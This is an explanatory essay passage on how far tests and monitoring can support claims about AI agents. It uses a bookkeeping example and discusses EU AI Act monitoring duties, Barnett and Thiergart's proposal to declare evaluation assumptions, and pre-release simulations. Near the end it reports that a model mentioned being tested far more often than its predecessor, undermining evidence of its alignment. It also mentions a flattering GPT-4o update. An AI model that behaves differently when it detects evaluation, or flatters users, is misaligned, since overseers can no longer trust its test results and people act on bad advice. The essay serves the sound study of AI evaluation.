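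Monitoring detects a failure only after it has happened. This is the standard objection to it, but the delay may be acceptable when the harm is reversible. If the agent miscategorizes five invoices a day and a bookkeeper checks every week, she has about 35 entries to correct, and the company loses only her time. OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update within days, which limited the harm but couldn't undo any decisions people had made on the model's advice.

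Whether a harm can be reversed often depends on how quickly someone finds it. A bank may be able to recall a fraudulent transfer after an hour but not after a month. If a harm can't be reversed, monitoring can protect only the next victim, so the owner needs a safeguard that prevents the first case, such as having the bank refuse payments to unapproved accounts.

### What EU law requires

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them in use. Under *Chapter IX*, a provider must collect and review experience from the system's use to identify any need for immediate corrective or preventive action. It must base this monitoring on a written plan, which forms part of the system's technical documentation. The European Commission was due to publish a template for the plan by February 2026. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026),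 which amended the Act in July, replaced this requirement with guidance that is due by 2 September 2027 and will include a template.

It is less clear when the duty takes effect in practice. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology law, lists monitoring and serious-incident reporting as applicable since 2 August 2026 for AI in certain regulated products. The Omnibus doesn't postpone the monitoring article, but it does postpone the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk. Those rules apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed uses, such as remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Because the duty covers only high-risk systems, it is hard to see how an authority could enforce it before those dates, so in practice it probably begins then.

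Many existing systems may be exempt for longer. If a high-risk system is already on the market when the postponed rules begin to apply, the Act covers it only if its design changes significantly after that. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The evidence on drift weighs against this exemption, since the four hospital systems in Kopanitsa's study became less well calibrated although nobody had changed them.

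An ordinary bookkeeping agent is probably not high-risk under the Act. If the owner wants the vendor to monitor it and report faults found at other companies, the contract will have to require it.

### Declaring the assumptions

Better evidence reduces the number of assumptions behind a claim but never removes them all. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that regulators require AI developers to publish and justify these assumptions, and that outside experts review the justifications. The proposal concerns tests for dangerous abilities, such as helping to design biological weapons. Barnett and Thiergart work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies catastrophic risks from AI.

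In these tests, evaluators list the ways a model could cause harm, design safer substitute tasks that require similar abilities, and try to get the model to do them. If it can't, they treat it as safe in that respect. Barnett and Thiergart identify three assumptions behind this conclusion.

1. The evaluators have thought of every relevant way the model could cause harm.
2. A model that fails the substitute task would also fail the dangerous one.
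3. The evaluators have drawn out the model's full ability.

The second assumption is that a system that fails the test cannot cause the harm. An evaluator looking for danger needs this to be true, whereas the owner using the invoice test needs a system that passes to succeed at work. The evaluator's assumption is false if the system can cause the harm in even one way the evaluator did not expect.

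Barnett and Thiergart list seven more assumptions for forecasts about future models. One is that warning signs will appear early enough before a dangerous ability for evaluators to catch them. They argue that development of high-risk systems should stop unless experts judge the assumptions very likely to hold. They also believe nobody can currently justify several of the assumptions, especially for systems that act on their own, so adopting their proposal in full would probably halt work on the most capable models. Someone who opposes a halt could still support the publication requirement, which would show buyers and regulators what a test result depends on.

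Barnett and Thiergart (2024) explain their doubts in a companion paper, *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, which argues that a test can set a lower bound on a model's abilities but not an upper one. Completing a task shows that a model has the ability, but a model that fails might have succeeded with better instructions or tools. In one benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a common type of software flaw. With better tools from other researchers, the same model exploited 71% at the first attempt and all of them with repeated attempts.

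A failed search for an ability can't prove an upper bound, but it can still be good evidence if the search was thorough. Barnett and Thiergart accept a version of this argument for deliberate misuse, where evaluators only have to be better than the attackers at drawing out the model's abilities. They see no equivalent for a model that acts on its own and may use abilities no person has found. A lower bound on ability is of limited use to the owner, who already knows that the agent can enter invoices and wants to know how often it will.

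Developers can record such assumptions in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe, which divides the main claim into smaller ones and gives the evidence for each. According to Barnett and Thiergart, safety cases for AI often rely on the premise that a model which doesn't show an ability in tests probably can't cause harm with it. Writing the premise down doesn't make it true, but it lets a reviewer challenge the premise without disputing every test result.

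### A claim with an expiry date

The owner began with the claim that the agent can run the accounts for a year. A version that the 200 invoices could support might read as follows:

"From 1 January to 31 March, the tested version of the agent will correctly enter at least 90% of typed dollar invoices from our thirty current suppliers. The bookkeeper will approve every payment. We will retest the agent before relying on it after 31 March, or sooner if one of the conditions below occurs."

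The claimed rate is lower than the test score because the score on only 200 invoices could have been partly luck. With 190 successes, the 95% lower limit on the success rate is just under 92%, which the owner rounded down to 90%. If the claim covers all 9,000 of the quarter's invoices, more than 900 wrong entries would refute it.

The owner has left out unsupervised payments because the test can't support a claim about them. A system that makes no serious errors in 200 tasks could still have a serious error rate of 1.5%, which would mean 135 serious errors in the quarter. A short safety case for the narrower claim would record what else that claim depends on.

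| Assumption | Evidence for it | Condition for an early retest |
|---|---|---|
| The answer key matches the company's own standard | The bookkeeper reviews 50 entries without knowing who made them | She rejects more than a few that match the key |
| This quarter's invoices resemble those in the test | The owner drew the test invoices at random from the same suppliers' files | A new supplier, currency, tax rate or type of bill |
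| The software stays the same | The contract fixes the version | Any update by the vendor |
| The agent's success rate holds up | The bookkeeper checks 100 random entries a month | Ten or more of the 100 are wrong |
| The bookkeeper catches serious errors | She finds the false payments that the owner plants | She misses one |

With a limit of ten wrong entries, an agent that still fails on 5% of invoices will trigger an unnecessary retest in about 3% of months. If its failure rate doubles to 10%, the monthly check has a 55% chance of triggering a retest in the first month and about an 80% chance within two. A lower limit would catch the change sooner but waste more of the bookkeeper's time on unnecessary retests.

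Any expiry date is partly arbitrary, since the agent won't suddenly get worse on that day. The date limits what Dewey called warranted assertibility, so the owner can't keep relying on an old test just because nothing has visibly gone wrong. Evidence from ChatGPT supports keeping the period short. Williams and colleagues found that the typical behaviour they tracked varied more within the life of one model than between one model and the next, although OpenAI's changes to the models' instructions may explain some of this variation.

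Their study also contains a bounded claim of this kind. They predicted that no new type of misaligned behaviour would appear in about 0.003% or more of responses in ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.4. They checked this on roughly 700,000 conversations from two weeks in March 2026 and found none. They also stated what the result assumes, including that their search would catch any new type that appeared at least ten times in the sample, so critics who doubt the search can test that assumption.

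Vendors could abuse bounded claims by making the scope so narrow that nothing can go wrong. The owner can guard against this by counting how many real invoices fall within the scope. If a third fall outside it because they are handwritten or in euros, the claim covers at most two thirds of the work, and the company still needs someone to do the rest.

### Which claims can come before release

Researchers disagree about how much anyone can establish about a system before it is in use. Williams and colleagues are fairly hopeful. They treat a developer's ability to predict a model's behaviour before release as a natural measure of how well the developer understands the model. They trace most of their largest errors to engineering problems they expect to reduce, but still recommend separate tests for rare and severe failures.

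*Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* takes the opposite view for driverless cars. It argues that because simulation and supervised driving have practical limits, developers must decide whether to deploy while still uncertain, and should justify the decision by their test results, the quality of their engineering, their safety culture and their readiness to learn from what happens next.

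The two positions are compatible when they concern failures of different frequency. A behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 responses will appear many times in a replay of 100,000 conversations, so there is little reason to wait until release to measure it. A failure that occurs once in 100 million miles is much harder to measure in advance, so the case for waiting is stronger, unless engineers can find and block the specific cause. The main dispute is over how realistic a simulation can become, and comparing forecasts with later results provides evidence on this.

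The dispute is harder to settle when models can recognise that they are being tested. Futurum's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI ran a deployment simulation for Astra, its most capable model, using more than 54,000 coding tasks from its own staff. Astra received about half as many flags for severe misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Transformer reports that Astra mentioned being tested much more often than Sol did. Apollo Research, which tested Astra separately, concluded that "low rates of misbehavior here do not provide substantial evidence" about whether the model is aligned.

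Apollo's conclusion concerns its own tests, and replayed tasks may be harder to recognise as tests. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 could barely distinguish replayed conversations from real ones, but this may not hold for Astra. The lower number of flags is good evidence about Astra's behaviour at work only if Astra mistook the replayed tasks for real ones.

For the gravest risks, Barnett and Thiergart reject both options. They don't believe current tests can show that a highly capable autonomous system is safe, and they think waiting for evidence from use could be disastrous, because a misaligned model might cause irreversible harm during training or while only its developer is using it. Their case depends on how likely such a model is, and records of ordinary use can't establish that likelihood. But if they are right about the danger, a staged release would begin too late, and the developer would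 need grounds for confidence before training the model.
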